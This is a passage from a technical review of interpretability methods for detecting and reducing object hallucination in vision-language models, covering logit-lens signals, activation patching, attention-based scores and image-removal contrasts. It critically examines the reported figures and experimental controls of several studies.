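Whether the middle layers hold the right answer depends heavily on which wrong answer the model gives. According to the study, they showed the right answer in 95% to 100% of wrong "no" answers, but in fewer than 5% of wrong "yes" answers. POPE has only two answers, so the middle layers nearly always favoured "yes" in both cases.

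Suppose LLaVA's middle layers favour "yes" for every question, whatever the picture shows. Every wrong "no" would then count as a case where the model had encoded the right answer, and no wrong "yes" would. Since 148 of LLaVA's 200 errors were wrong "no" answers, the signal would appear in 74% of errors, close to the reported 74.5%, despite carrying no information about the image.

The model's correct "no" answers would provide a direct test. If the middle layers favour "yes" for those too, the signal reflects a general lean, and if they favour "no", it reflects something about the picture. Zhang does not report this comparison. Zhang does report that the right word was among the five most probable at layer 19 for 98.5% of LLaVA's correct answers, but "yes" and "no" can both be in the top five, so this figure doesn't show which one the layer favoured.

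The evidence from the other two models is harder to interpret because the study's figures conflict. Its breakdown of errors implies that the middle layers showed the correct "no" in 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers (43%) and 16 of InternVL3's 116 (14%), well above 5%. But by the same breakdown, at most 88% of Qwen's errors and 50% of InternVL3's could contain a signal, which is less than the reported rates. Zhang notes that the breakdown changes with the choice of layers. If these models don't always lean towards "yes", accepting the right answer from any layer becomes a concern, because a model whose middle layers switched between "yes" and "no" would show the right answer at some point on every question.

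A lean towards "yes" would also explain the result of one of the study's attempts at correction. Zhang added the word scores from LLaVA's layer 12 to its final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers that had the signal, 6 of 7 that lacked it, and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant push towards "yes" would do the same, and would also turn some correct "no" answers into errors. Zhang reports that applying a single correction to the whole benchmark didn't improve overall accuracy.

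### What the patching test could show

In this test, activation patching copies a hidden state from one run (the donor) into the same layer and position of another run (the receiver). The receiver's remaining layers then continue from the copied state.

Zhang's receivers were questions that the model got wrong, and Zhang counted a switch to the right answer as a success. The test is uninformative because the donors were questions that the model answered correctly but whose correct answer was the opposite of the receiver's.

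Suppose a photograph shows a dog, but the model answers "no" when asked whether there is one. The correct answer is "yes", so the donor must be a question whose correct answer is "no", such as one about a cat that isn't in the picture. The model answers the donor question correctly, so the donor's state supports "no". Even if that state completely controlled the output, copying it into the receiver would leave the wrong answer unchanged. We should therefore expect zero corrections whether or not the middle layers matter.

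Zhang chose these donors to avoid the opposite problem, that a donor with the answer "yes" might impose its own "yes" on the receiver. That would show that states at this layer can control the answer, but not that the receiver's own encoded "yes" had any effect. A researcher could test the receiver's own signal by weakening or strengthening it in place and measuring the change in the probability of "yes".

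A closer match between donor and receiver would also help. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) pairs each input the model answers wrongly with a corresponding one it answers correctly, then copies states from the correct run into the wrong one. The paper uses this test because its probes can predict correctness from the hidden states before the model answers, but that does not establish that the model has solved the task internally.

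Even with suitable donors, the results would not rule out a small effect. The upper ends of all three intervals are above 5%, the threshold Zhang set for a real effect.

Zhang also patched individual attention heads. Zhang reports no corrections in 12,600 runs on Qwen, but the listed numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, and the appendix mentions one correction. On LLaVA, the best head corrected one of 32 errors. The one clear exception was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3, which corrected 13 of 50 errors and then 16 of 50 in a separate sample.

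| What replaced the head's output | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| The donor's output for the same head | 16 of 50 |
| Random noise of the same size | 7 of 50 |
| Zeros | 5 of 50 |
| Patch at another head in the same layer | 0 of 50 |
| Patch at head 2 in the layer before | 3 of 50 |

The location matters, since patching the other head corrected nothing. But the donor supports the wrong answer, so the corrections can't come from transferring its answer. Noise at the same head also corrected some errors, and the difference between noise and the donor's output was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Perhaps the head normally helps to produce the wrong "yes" or "no", and disturbing it sometimes switches the model to the other answer. The head puts 96% of its attention on its own position and only 0.3% on the image, so it is unlikely to be where the model collects visual evidence.

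### Comparing layers with and without the image

A lean towards "yes" would also appear without a picture, so running the model without one could separate the lean from visual evidence. Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations*, use such a comparison in a method called EVA. At each step of writing, they run the model once with the image and once with the text alone. They apply the logit lens to layers 20 to 28 of 32 and compare the two sets of word probabilities, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

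JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The sums run over the most likely next words. The divergence is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two runs favour entirely different words. EVA chooses the layer where it is highest and changes the final word scores:

new scores = final + α · a · [middle + d · (middle − middle without image)]

Here "middle" stands for the chosen layer's word scores, a is that layer's highest word probability, d is its divergence, and α is a constant the researchers tune.

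In one example, a model wrote "truck" when the correct word was "motorcycle". The probability of "motorcycle" rose with the divergence at layers 22 and 23, then fell at layer 24, where the probability of "truck" peaked. "Truck" also became more likely in the run without the image, which suggests that the language prior overrode the visual answer.

EVA reduced hallucinations in all four 7-billion-parameter models tested. When LLaVA-1.5 always chose its most probable word, EVA raised its F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) on POPE from 82.2 to 87.1 and cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 35.6%. DeCo, an older method that adds a middle layer's scores without the image-free run, reached 86.7 and 37.8%, so most of LLaVA's gain doesn't require comparing runs with and without the image. That comparison mattered more for MiniGPT-4 with random sampling, where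 EVA scored 74.7 on POPE and DeCo 63.8.

The caption results need some care because CHAIR doesn't penalise a model for leaving things out. For Qwen-VL, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 46.0% to 6.8%, but Zhou and colleagues warn that its captions may have been very short.

The EVA paper calls the difference between the two runs "visual factual knowledge", but the difference measures only the influence of the image, which may push the model toward a wrong answer. If the model mistakes a rumpled blanket for a dog, the image raises the probability of "dog" and EVA raises it further. The method should help mainly when the image favors the right word and the language prior favors a different one.

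EVA shows that adding information from middle layers to the output can correct a wrong answer. It doesn't show that later layers caused the error by suppressing that information, because adding a helpful signal can also correct an error that had some other cause.

### Diagnosing an error and causing it

A detector can use a signal that doesn't affect the answer. If a probe can read "red" from the image tokens while the model answers "green", the disagreement is a useful warning even if no later layer uses that information. Such a signal may be especially useful because it doesn't affect the output. If the output fully reflected the evidence for "red", the model would either answer correctly or give "green" a lower probability, and the output alone would provide much of the warning.

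VELens needs to know the right answer and where the object is, so it is not yet a detector of this kind. A working version would have to score every colour and flag any answer that differed from the best-supported colour. It would also have to avoid flagging correct answers, and the share of errors with evidence for the right answer does not measure how often it would wrongly flag them.

To show that the unused signal explains the error, researchers need to intervene in both directions. Restoring the signal in a run that fails should correct the answer, and removing it from a similar run that succeeds should produce the error. Any large disturbance can change a close decision, so researchers also need to check that signals from unrelated runs and noise of the same size have much less effect.

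This distinction matters most to someone who wants to repair a model. A high share of errors had readable evidence, but about three quarters of those errors remained when Veikherman and colleagues raised attention to the object, so most may not be easy to correct. The evidence may not have been in a form that the model could use, or something other than weak attention may have kept it out of the answer.

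## What does attention to the image reveal?

An image can affect a caption only through attention, so if a model attends little to the image just before it writes "dog", the word may have come from the model's language prior. Several detectors use this idea and work fairly well on captions. But an attention weight only shows how strongly a head attends to the image, which can differ a lot from how much the image contributed to the word.

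### Blocking the path from image to text

Researchers can test which attention matters by blocking some of it and seeing what changes, a method called attention knockout. Kaduri and colleagues did this in 2024 with InternVL2-76B, an open VLM several times larger than most models in this literature. They extended the mask that normally blocks attention to later positions so that it also blocked attention from chosen positions to the image. The attention was then redistributed among the positions left unmasked.

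The model described 80 COCO photographs with and without the knockout. GPT-4 listed the objects in both captions, and the researchers computed the F1 score of the new list against the original one. F1 therefore measures how well the new caption preserves the objects in the original, including any hallucinated ones. In practice, the maximum score is about 0.8, because GPT-4 doesn't always match objects consistently.

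When the caption's positions could not attend directly to the image in any layer, F1 fell to 0.4. The captions still named the main objects, because the question's positions had collected information about the image and the caption's positions could attend to them. The captions mainly lost details. For example, a caption for an image of a cat in a bathroom sink still mentioned the cat and the sink but left out the toothpaste and the mouthwash.

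Blocking attention from the question's positions to the image instead reduced F1 to zero. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that these positions hold an essential summary of the image. However, the model's replies were refusals, including a claim that it had no access to visual content. The zero may therefore mean that the model behaved as if it had received no image, even though the caption's positions could still attend to the image.

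Most of the transfer happened in the middle layers. When attention to the image was blocked everywhere except layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the model, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the transfer happened in layers 4 to 20.

Attention to the image was highest in other layers. In InternVL2, these were layers 0 to 5, where blocking that attention made little difference, so a large attention weight can evidently have little effect on the caption.

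### Two scores from one attention row

The table shows invented rows of attention weights for the position where a model predicts "dog", in a layer with two heads.

| | Start marker | Lamp patch | Cushion patch | Blanket patch | Wall patch | Instruction | Caption so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Head 2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
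| Average | 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced the Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR). It adds up the weights on the image tokens, averages over the H heads in each layer, and sums over a range of layers:

SVAR = sum over layers 5 to 18 of (1/H) · sum over heads of (attention to image tokens)

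In the example, the heads put 0.25 and 0.05 of their attention on the image, so the layer's average is 0.15. If all 14 layers had the same average, SVAR would be 2.1.

The Prelim Attention Score (PAS), from Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, does the same for the words already written, which they call the "prelim". It uses a single layer, by default the first:

PAS = (1/H) · sum over heads of (attention to the caption so far)

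If the table showed the first layer, PAS would be 0.35. A low SVAR or a high PAS counts as a sign of hallucination. If "sofa" averaged 0.30 on the image and 0.20 on the caption in every layer, its SVAR would be 4.2 and its PAS 0.20, so "dog" would look more likely to be a hallucination by both scores.

The choice of layers 5 to 18 comes from an analysis of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention to the image stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26, but the logit lens decoded image tokens to relevant words only from about layer 19. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers in this range collect visual information and the later ones interpret it. If so, the later layers would have little to interpret when a word collects little visual information in the earlier ones. SVAR reached an AUROC of 0.74 on captions of 2,000 COCO images, which contained 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object mentions.

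Hoang-Xuan and colleagues started from information theory. If the image hardly changes the prediction of the next word, they reasoned, the word is likely to be a hallucination. They measured the change as

H(next word | caption, instruction) − H(next word | caption, instruction, image)

The model's ordinary output gives the second term. For the first, they averaged its predictions over a fixed set of other photographs, one for each kind of object. They call the difference mutual information, although it can be negative for a single photograph and mutual information cannot. They also tried a simpler version, which subtracts the word's average raw score with the other photographs from its raw score with the real one. Either version needs 80 extra runs on COCO, so they proposed PAS as a substitute that needs less computation.

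The table gives the AUROC on COCO captions for three models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.760 |
| SVAR | 0.815 | 0.880 | 0.719 |
| Entropy difference | 0.717 | 0.840 | 0.649 |
| Raw score difference | 0.766 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| PAS | 0.842 | 0.856 | 0.845 |

PAS was steadier than SVAR, mainly because SVAR did poorly on Shikra. The supplement to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* warns of this problem, because Shikra puts a lot of attention on the image in nearly every layer. The study's comparison of PAS with GLSim, the similarity score from Park and Li, is less convincing because it reports an AUROC of 0.64 for GLSim on LLaVA, while three other studies measured 0.83 to 0.84, about the same as PAS.

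### What does PAS pick up?

In LLaVA's first layer, attention to the caption so far had an AUROC of 0.842, hardly better than attention to the image (0.841), the instruction (0.839) or the start marker (0.831). Some overlap is inevitable because the four shares sum to 1. Still, the small differences give reason to doubt Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that a high PAS reveals an "alternative operating mode" in which the model relies on its own text and ignores the image.

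The first layer is also an unlikely place for such a mode. Image tokens can affect the attention weights there, but a text position holds no information about the photograph before that layer, so it cannot yet encode whether the photograph shows a dog. The knockout experiments suggest that attention to the image in the earliest layers has little effect on the caption.

Much of the accuracy of PAS may come from something else that varies with hallucination, possibly how late the word appears. Both *HaloProbe* (2026) and the Princeton study by Chen and colleagues found that attention scores depend on position.

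### Similar attention for real and hallucinated objects

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, dispute the idea that hallucinated words receive too little visual attention. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 COCO images and measured attention to the image in layers 20 to 27, where it was highest apart from the first few layers. Attention did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects. The supplement reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, each measured over its own range of layers.

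This result is compatible with the SVAR study, which found its difference in layers 5 to 18. The knockout results for LLaVA also point to earlier layers. So does an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who raised the attention to the image, especially to patches with large scores across many heads. The table shows how this change affected LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions.

| Layers changed | Captions with a hallucinated object | F1 for objects |
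|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 77.2 |

F1 stayed stable, so the model probably didn't just mention fewer objects. Attention in layers 20 to 27 therefore seems to matter less for hallucination than attention in earlier layers. Equal attention in layers 20 to 27 doesn't rule out a shortage in earlier layers, but it does show that the difference in SVAR depends on which layers are chosen.

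Wang and colleagues propose checking what the attended patches contain. Their consistency check has four steps:

1. Keep the nouns in the caption whose average attention to the image in layers 20 to 27 is above 0.15.
2. For each noun, find the three image tokens with the most attention.
3. Use the logit lens to find the most probable word for each of those tokens.
4. Flag the noun if the decoded words do not match it or a close synonym.

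In one picture, a model mentioned a handbag that wasn't there. Its attention was on folds of clothing and small shadows, which decoded to "bottle", so the check would flag the handbag. On 500 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the check had an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for both SVAR and Internal Confidence. The study doesn't report AUROC for any of them, so part of the gap could come from how well each threshold suited the data.

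Unlike Internal Confidence, the consistency check uses only the patches that the word's position attends to, so an accidental match is less likely. It would still miss the hallucinated dog on the sofa if that position attended to the rumpled blanket and the blanket's patches decoded to "dog".

### Testing whether the attended patches matter

Wang and colleagues also masked the most attended patches and had the model describe the image again. If the hallucinated object disappeared, they blamed "visual uncertainty", meaning that an ambiguous patch had prompted the word. If it remained, they blamed a "contextual prior", as when a model kept mentioning a microwave in a kitchen that had none. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual uncertainty was about twice as common.

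That ratio probably overstates the role of the patches, because masking can change the whole caption. In one of the study's examples, masking removed a hallucinated bicycle, but it also shortened the caption and removed the mention of a parked car. A hallucination could disappear this way even if it had no link to the masked patches. Masking an equal number of random patches would show how often this happens.

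The attended patches were also less informative when the hallucination persisted. They often decoded to something that was actually in the image, such as a vent in the kitchen with the hallucinated microwave. The consistency check can flag these errors because "vent" doesn't match "microwave", but the attention doesn't explain why the model mentioned a microwave.

### Scattered attention and weak matches

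Attention to a real object often concentrates on the object itself. Kaduri and colleagues tested this on 231 details that disappeared from InternVL2's captions when the caption tokens could not attend directly to the image. In the middle layers of the unmodified model, attention peaked on the right object, or within one image token of it, for nearly 73% of these details.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, use this pattern for detection. They argue that a hallucinated word may have weak attention to many unrelated patches, which can add up to a misleadingly high total. Their Attention Dispersion Score starts from the average attention map over all heads in one layer. It keeps the top 10% of patches, groups those that touch, and discards very small groups. It then computes

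dispersion = (1 − m) · E

Here m is the attention on the remaining groups, and E is the entropy of the attention on patches outside the top 10%, scaled so that an even spread gives a value close to 1. Suppose a word has 20% of its attention on the image, with 0.12 in one compact group, and E is 0.9. The score is (1 − 0.12) × 0.9, or about 0.79. If the attention is so scattered that no group remains, m is 0, and an E of 0.95 gives a score of 0.95.

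As the formula is written, the dispersion score also depends on the total amount of attention, so it overlaps with SVAR. If the word in the first case had twice as much attention on every patch, m would be 0.24 and the score would fall to about 0.68, even though the attention would be just as scattered.

A separate measure, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency, checks whether any part of the image matches the word. It computes the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state and every image patch in the same layer, then averages the highest values, by default the top 5%. GLSim's local score is similar but uses the logit lens to choose the patches.

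Nguyen and colleagues computed both measures at every layer and trained a classifier on the results. They used captions of 4,000 COCO images, held back 10% for testing, and had GPT-4o label the hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC from their main comparison, then results from a separate experiment in which they added their measures to SVAR.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
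|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR, main comparison | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Dispersion and grounding, main comparison | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SVAR, separate experiment | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| SVAR with dispersion and grounding | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.895 |

SVAR did much better on LLaVA and Qwen in the separate experiment than in the main comparison, so the main comparison may exaggerate the advantage of the new measures. Adding them to the stronger version of SVAR improved the score by only 0.02 to 0.04. This is still useful evidence that the location of attention and the match with the image provide information beyond the amount of attention.

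The advantage was also small on POPE, where LLaVA gave 3,339 correct answers and 217 wrong ones. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative, MetaToken, and 0.37 for SVAR. An AUROC below 0.5 means SVAR tended to give wrong answers lower suspicion scores than correct ones. A score that works on captions may therefore fail on yes/no questions.

### Why a weight does not measure influence

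An attention head computes a value vector from the hidden state at each attended position, scales it by the attention weight, and adds up the results. SVAR and PAS ignore the value vectors, although their length and direction both affect the output. A position with a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.03, while a position with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.10. Attention to an empty cushion might add a vector whose direction lowers the probability of "dog", in which case more attention to the image would help to prevent the hallucination.

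Large weights can also go to positions with little useful content. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no position is relevant. Positions that collect such attention are called attention sinks. The start marker is often one, and so are some background patches, such as the inert tokens that decoded to "kwiet". A sink among the image tokens raises SVAR even if it adds no evidence about the object. *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) proposes strengthening visual sinks in the shallow layers to reduce hallucination, so removing sinks may not be the right response.

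Averaging over heads hides further differences. In the example row, one head puts 0.25 on the image and the other 0.05, but two heads with 0.15 each would give the same SVAR. Jiang and colleagues describe cases where different heads attended to different objects when the word was hallucinated, whereas for a real bus the heads attended to the bus. They also trained a small neural network on the separate image share of every head in layers 5 to 18, which reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for SVAR. Training probably accounts for some of the gain, and the network may have learned to use a word's position, but the average does discard useful information. Layers 0 to 4 gave an AUROC of 0.896, so the advantage of the middle layers nearly disappears when a detector can use each head separately.

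Information about the image can also reach a word indirectly, through the positions of the question and of earlier words in the caption, which store some of it. When a model writes "cushion" after "sofa", it may read visual information from the position of "sofa" without attending to the image at all. A low attention weight on the image therefore doesn't show that the word came from the language prior. The feed-forward layers also shape the word. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* found that attention mainly rearranges information the model already has, while the feed-forward layers introduce more of the new meaning.

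To measure influence, researchers have to change something and see whether the word changes. For example, they could block attention from the position that predicts "dog" to the blanket patches and record how far the probability of "dog" falls. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' raw score difference does something similar by swapping the whole photograph. It measures the image's influence more directly than PAS does, yet PAS detected hallucinations better on LLaVA and Shikra. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that their set of substitute photographs may have been too small to give a reliable average. Alternatively, PAS may gain accuracy from cues unrelated to the image.

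## Can the interaction between image and text be measured directly?

Attention weights are only a proxy for how much the image contributed to a word. Researchers can measure the contribution more directly by removing the image, the text or both and recording what changes. But the usual formula for interaction combines two opposite effects into one score. There is also little evidence so far that these scores detect hallucinations well.

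### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

Information that an image and a text provide about a label is redundant if either input alone provides it, unique if only one of them does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together.

In the first, a photograph shows a dog or a cat and a caption names a dog or a cat, with all four combinations equally common. The label is whether the caption is a hallucination.

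| Photograph | Caption | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | "dog" | No |
| Dog | "cat" | Yes |
| Cat | "dog" | Yes |
| Cat | "cat" | No |

This pattern is an exclusive-or. Knowing only the photograph or only the caption leaves the chance of a hallucination at one half. Knowing both determines whether one occurs, which is one full bit of information, so all of the information is synergistic.

In the second example, the label is the animal, and the question happens to name it, as in "What is the dog doing?"

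| Photograph | Question mentions | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Cat | Cat |

Here the question repeats what the photograph shows. Either input alone gives the whole bit, so all of the information is redundant.

A natural way to measure interaction is to take the information from both inputs together and subtract what each gives alone:

interaction = total − image alone − text alone

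This is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the exclusive-or and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for copying. The general case explains why. If R is the redundant information, S the synergy, and U the unique part of each input, then

total = R + U_image + U_text + S

image alone = R + U_image

text alone = R + U_text

and the interaction is S − R. A task with one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy would therefore score zero, the same as a task with neither. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, point out that these equations can't determine all four quantities. Researchers need a separate definition of redundancy, and they have proposed several that give different answers.

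By the data processing inequality, comparing the photograph with the caption adds no information beyond what the two already contain, but it can make the result easier for a probe to detect.

### Scoring a word four times

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *INTER*, apply the subtraction to the model's word scores before the softmax. Their formula comes from game theory, where it measures what a coalition of players achieves beyond its members' separate contributions. The players here are the image and the user's prompt. The method runs the model with both, with the image alone, with the prompt alone and with neither, using random noise in place of a missing image and an empty text in place of a missing prompt. For each candidate word,

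interaction = score(both) − score(image) − score(prompt) + score(neither)

Suppose a model gives "dog" a score of 6 with both the image and the prompt, 3 with only the image, 4 with only the prompt and 2 with neither. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, where the 2 is a baseline.

INTER adds this number to the word's ordinary score, but only at steps where the interaction varies enough between candidate words. This can lower a word's score when the image and prompt both support it. If "dog" scores 6 with both inputs, 6 with either one alone and 0 with neither, the interaction is −6, and adding it reduces the word's score to 0.

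Dong and colleagues give evidence that the interaction matters. Its average size was above zero in all four models they tested, ranging from 0.06 to 2.10. This is weak evidence, because the average would be zero only if the effects of image and prompt always added up exactly. They also found that the interaction varied more between candidates when the model was about to write a content word than when it was about to write a connecting word. This variation distinguished the two types of word better than chance (AUROC above 0.5), but the result is about word types rather than hallucination.

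The third test comes closest to detection. On MME, a set of yes/no questions, the researchers sorted the answers by interaction and divided them into groups of 50. Groups with a higher average interaction had more correct answers, and this correlation was stronger than the one for the image's or the prompt's separate contribution. Averaging over 50 answers removes most of the noise, so interaction could correlate strongly with accuracy across groups and still be a poor predictor of whether a single answer is correct.

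The main experiments test INTER as a way to reduce hallucinations. On the COCO version of POPE, it raised the F1 score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.7 to 85.7 when the model sampled words at random. When the model always chose its most probable word, the score rose only from 84.5 to 86.4. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from making the sampling less random. INTER also reduced the share of the model's long captions that contained a hallucinated object from 54.0% to 51.8% with random sampling, but left it at 48.8% when the model always chose its most probable word.

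INTER only contrasts outputs and doesn't use intermediate signals. It needs four forward passes per word. Because these can run as one batch, Dong and colleagues consider the extra running time negligible, though the computer still does several times the work.

### The balance inside attention heads

Qin and colleagues' method, HEAL, does look at an intermediate step. At each step of writing, it computes a head's output normally, then with noise in place of the image tokens, the text tokens or both. It measures how far each altered output is from the normal one:

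distance = (1 − cos(normal, altered)) / 2

The four terms are

total = distance with both removed

visual = total − distance with only the text removed

language = total − distance with only the image removed

joint = total − visual − language

The visual term is how much closer the output gets to normal when the image is put back after both inputs have been removed. If the output's distance from normal is 0.40 with both removed, 0.25 without the text and 0.20 without the image, the visual term is 0.15, the language term is 0.20 and the joint term is the remaining 0.05. Qin and colleagues note that the joint term is not true synergy. If the distances behave like amounts of information, it approximates synergy minus redundancy (S − R).

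HEAL first discards heads that have very little effect. It then computes each remaining head's visual share, visual / (visual + language), which is 0.43 in the example. It classifies heads with an unusually high share as visual heads, those with an unusually low share as language heads, and the rest as "synergy heads".

The name "synergy head" is misleading because the classification ignores the joint term. Suppose a head's output stays the same when either input is missing but moves by 0.40 when both are. Its visual and language terms are both 0.40, and its joint term is −0.40. Its visual share is one half, so it would typically count as a synergy head, although everything it carries is redundant. In a head that behaves like the exclusive-or, losing one input has the same effect as losing both, so the visual and language terms are zero and the visual share is undefined.

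The study's central finding is that the balance in these heads shifts towards language when a token is hallucinated. In captions by LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, totalling about 9,000 tokens, the visual and language proportions averaged 0.43 and 0.54 for correct tokens, compared with 0.28 and 0.62 for hallucinated ones. The shift persisted when the researchers replaced the inputs with zeros, a different kind of noise, or tokens from another example. But they report only averages, with no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the balance separates individual hallucinated tokens from correct ones.

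The language term may also contain visual information. HEAL replaces tokens inside each layer, and by the middle layers the text positions already contain information about the image, so replacing the text tokens there also removes some of that information.

To reduce hallucinations, HEAL rescales the value vectors of image and text tokens so that every synergy head has the same target visual share. With a target of 0.5, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated at least one object in about 37% of its captions, down from 51.0%. The captions were nearly as long as before and mentioned more of the objects that were present, so the model didn't reduce hallucinations by leaving things out.

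Qin and colleagues take the effect of changing the target as evidence that the imbalance causes hallucinations. They show examples where a lower visual share introduced an error and a higher one removed it. Their caption results for different targets don't fit this explanation well.

| Target visual share | LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions with a hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions with a hallucination |
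|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 51.0% | 27.2% |
| 0.3 | 39.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.4 | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 36.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.6 | 37.4% | 24.1% |
| 0.7 | 38.1% | 24.9% |

The average proportions for hallucinated tokens, 0.28 and 0.62, correspond to a visual share of about 0.31. Setting every synergy head to 0.3 should have kept the hallucination rate high if that balance caused the errors, but it produced most of the improvement. The benefit may come from making the heads more alike or from the rescaling itself, with only a little from giving the image more influence. Randomly rescaling the heads by similar amounts would help distinguish these explanations.

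HEAL computes attention four times within a single forward pass, which takes less compute than four complete passes, and it updates the types of heads only every ten steps. Qin and colleagues tested it only for reducing hallucinations. They did not evaluate the visual share as a detection score, though it could serve as one.

### Removing only the image

A contrastive probe needs just two forward passes per word, one with the visual features and one without. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, set the features to zero for the second pass and compute

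Δ(word) = log P(word | image, text) − log P(word | text)

If the image raises the probability of "sofa" from 0.05 to 0.60, Δ is about 2.5. If "dog" has a probability of 0.35 with the image and 0.30 without it, Δ is only about 0.15, which suggests that the word came from the language prior.

This contrast corresponds to the image's unique information plus the synergy. It leaves out redundancy, so it understates the image's support for words that the text already makes likely. After "a plate of food and a", the text alone may make "fork" so likely that a fork in the photograph hardly changes the probability, and Δ is close to zero even though the word is correct.

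Zhao and colleagues tested the score as a detector. On captions of 50 COCO images, Δ had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.380 for the entropy of the output and 0.401 for the model's confidence. They conclude that Δ captures something the other two miss. But both baselines are below chance, and reversing their scores would give 0.620 for entropy and 0.599 for confidence, both better than Δ. On 100 images, the AUROC of Δ was 0.574.

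The low values may partly reflect which words were scored. The larger test had 9,397 items, or about 94 per image, which is roughly the length of a caption, so it seems to include words such as "the" that are almost never hallucinations and rarely depend on the image. When Hoang-Xuan and colleagues scored only object mentions, their raw score difference, computed by swapping the photograph for others, reached 0.766 for LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues' numbers may understate how well image removal works, but a direct comparison would need the same words and model.

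How the image is removed also matters. For InstructBLIP, Δ was close to zero throughout. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the module between the vision encoder and the language model, whose learned inputs dominate the result. A small Δ therefore doesn't show that InstructBLIP ignored the image.

To reduce hallucinations, the method lowers the scores of words with a small Δ. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 3.55 with this method, compared with 1.69 for the best alternative. Zhao and colleagues warn that the scores came from a single GPT-based judge, which may have favoured cautious answers. The gain on captions was much smaller. The share with a hallucinated object fell from 56.2% to 53.0%, and the captions were about 7% shorter.

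Δ uses only outputs, but image removal doesn't have to: Zhou and colleagues' EVA makes a similar comparison at middle layers.

### Correlations among neurons

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, remove nothing. They run the model once on the image and text and look at how the numbers in its hidden states vary together. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of the hidden state, such as the 300th of 4,096. Its values at all image and text positions form a profile, and the method computes the correlation between the profiles of every pair of neurons in a layer:

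W_ij = corr(profile of neuron i, profile of neuron j)

It keeps only the strongest correlations, at most 20% of the pairs, and uses them as the edges of a graph whose nodes are neurons. A small graph neural network then classifies the answer as hallucinated or not. This network receives the correlations and the identity of each neuron, but not the hidden-state values.

This intermediate signal takes one forward pass to compute, and the researchers tested it as a detector on MHaluBench, a hallucination benchmark. As a control, they trained probes on text alone, using either averaged standard word vectors or text length. The table gives the accuracy.

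| Input to the classifier | InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word vector | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Text length | 50.0% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Neuron correlations | 78.9% | 91.0% | 90.8% |

The correlations contain more information than these simple text features. But averaging word vectors discards word order and most of the meaning, so the control doesn't show that the extra signal comes from the image. Even without an image, a VLM's hidden states would represent the text much better than averaged word vectors do. Running the same graph probe with the image removed would be a fairer control, and an ordinary probe on the hidden states would show whether the correlations add anything to the hidden states themselves.

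The text baselines use a "question–answer prompt", which suggests the models may have read existing answers instead of writing their own. If so, the probe tests whether it can detect a mismatch in someone else's answer from a model's states, which may be easier than detecting the model's own error. He and colleagues present the result as evidence that the correlations are informative, not as a competitive detector. The result also doesn't measure interaction in the sense of synergy, because they never compare runs with and without an input.

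### When the image leads to the wrong word

The main objection to measures based on removing inputs is that an image can strongly affect a word even when the model misreads the image. If a rumpled blanket on the sofa raises the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.35, Δ is about 1.9 and the word looks well supported. The table shows the four possible cases.

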